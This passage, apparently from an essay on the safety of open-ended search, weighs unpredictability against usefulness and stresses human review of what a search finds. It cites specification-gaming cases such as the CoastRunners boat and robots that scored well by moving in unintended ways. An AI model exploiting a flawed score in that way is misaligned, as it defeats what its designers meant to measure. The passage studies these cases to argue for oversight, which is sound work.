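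The paper's evidence from nature is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, which suggests that people can steer what an open-ended process has already made. But the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without reducing the problem they were meant to solve. The paper makes few confident recommendations. One experiment it proposes is to search for as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall.

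Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, argue more formally that nobody can say in advance what an open-ended system will produce, and therefore whether it will be safe. This follows from their definition of an open-ended system as one whose products are both novel and learnable. Products are novel if an observer who stops learning today will always find some later product harder to predict. They are learnable if seeing more of them helps an observer predict later ones. The paper adds that safety, speed and novelty cannot all be high at once, so drug discovery, for example, should give up some speed and novelty.

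Open-ended systems are unpredictable by definition, but they are not necessarily dangerous. A robot confined to a tabletop with twelve pegs can keep surprising its designers without being able to break a vase. The harm an unforeseen product can do depends on what it can affect, whether anyone checks it before use, and how quickly new products appear. Sheth and colleagues also contrast open-ended systems with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward gives some idea of what an agent will do. This difference is one of degree, since nobody predicted the burning boat in CoastRunners from its reward.

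Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, argues that the same unpredictability can be useful, because a search for variety can generate unusual situations that reveal hidden faults in a trained system before anyone relies on it. In one of his examples, a single run of such a search produced a set of different images that a vision system confidently misidentified. In another, researchers used novelty search to look for unexpected behaviour in a robot's navigation and a car's door-lock controls.

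These examples concern faults in trained systems, but the method can also reveal faults in a score. Searches for variety produced both the upside-down robot and the humanoid that pushed itself along on its hips. The flaw did not show in their scores, and people noticed it only because they looked at the unusual solutions and knew what they had meant by walking.

Which argument carries more weight depends largely on whether the search runs in a simulator or in the real world. Each new way that a simulated robot finds to break a vase is a useful warning to its designer, but a robot searching in a house would break real vases. Lehman points out that a random mutation of a safe controller may not be safe, so a search that runs in the real world probably needs some human oversight.

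People also have to be able to review what the search finds. Watching a two-minute recording from each cell of a 25-cell grid takes less than an hour. Doing the same for the 15,625 cells of the six-legged robot's grid would take about 520 hours, so somebody would have to choose which recordings to watch, or leave the choice to an automatic judge that has its own blind spots.
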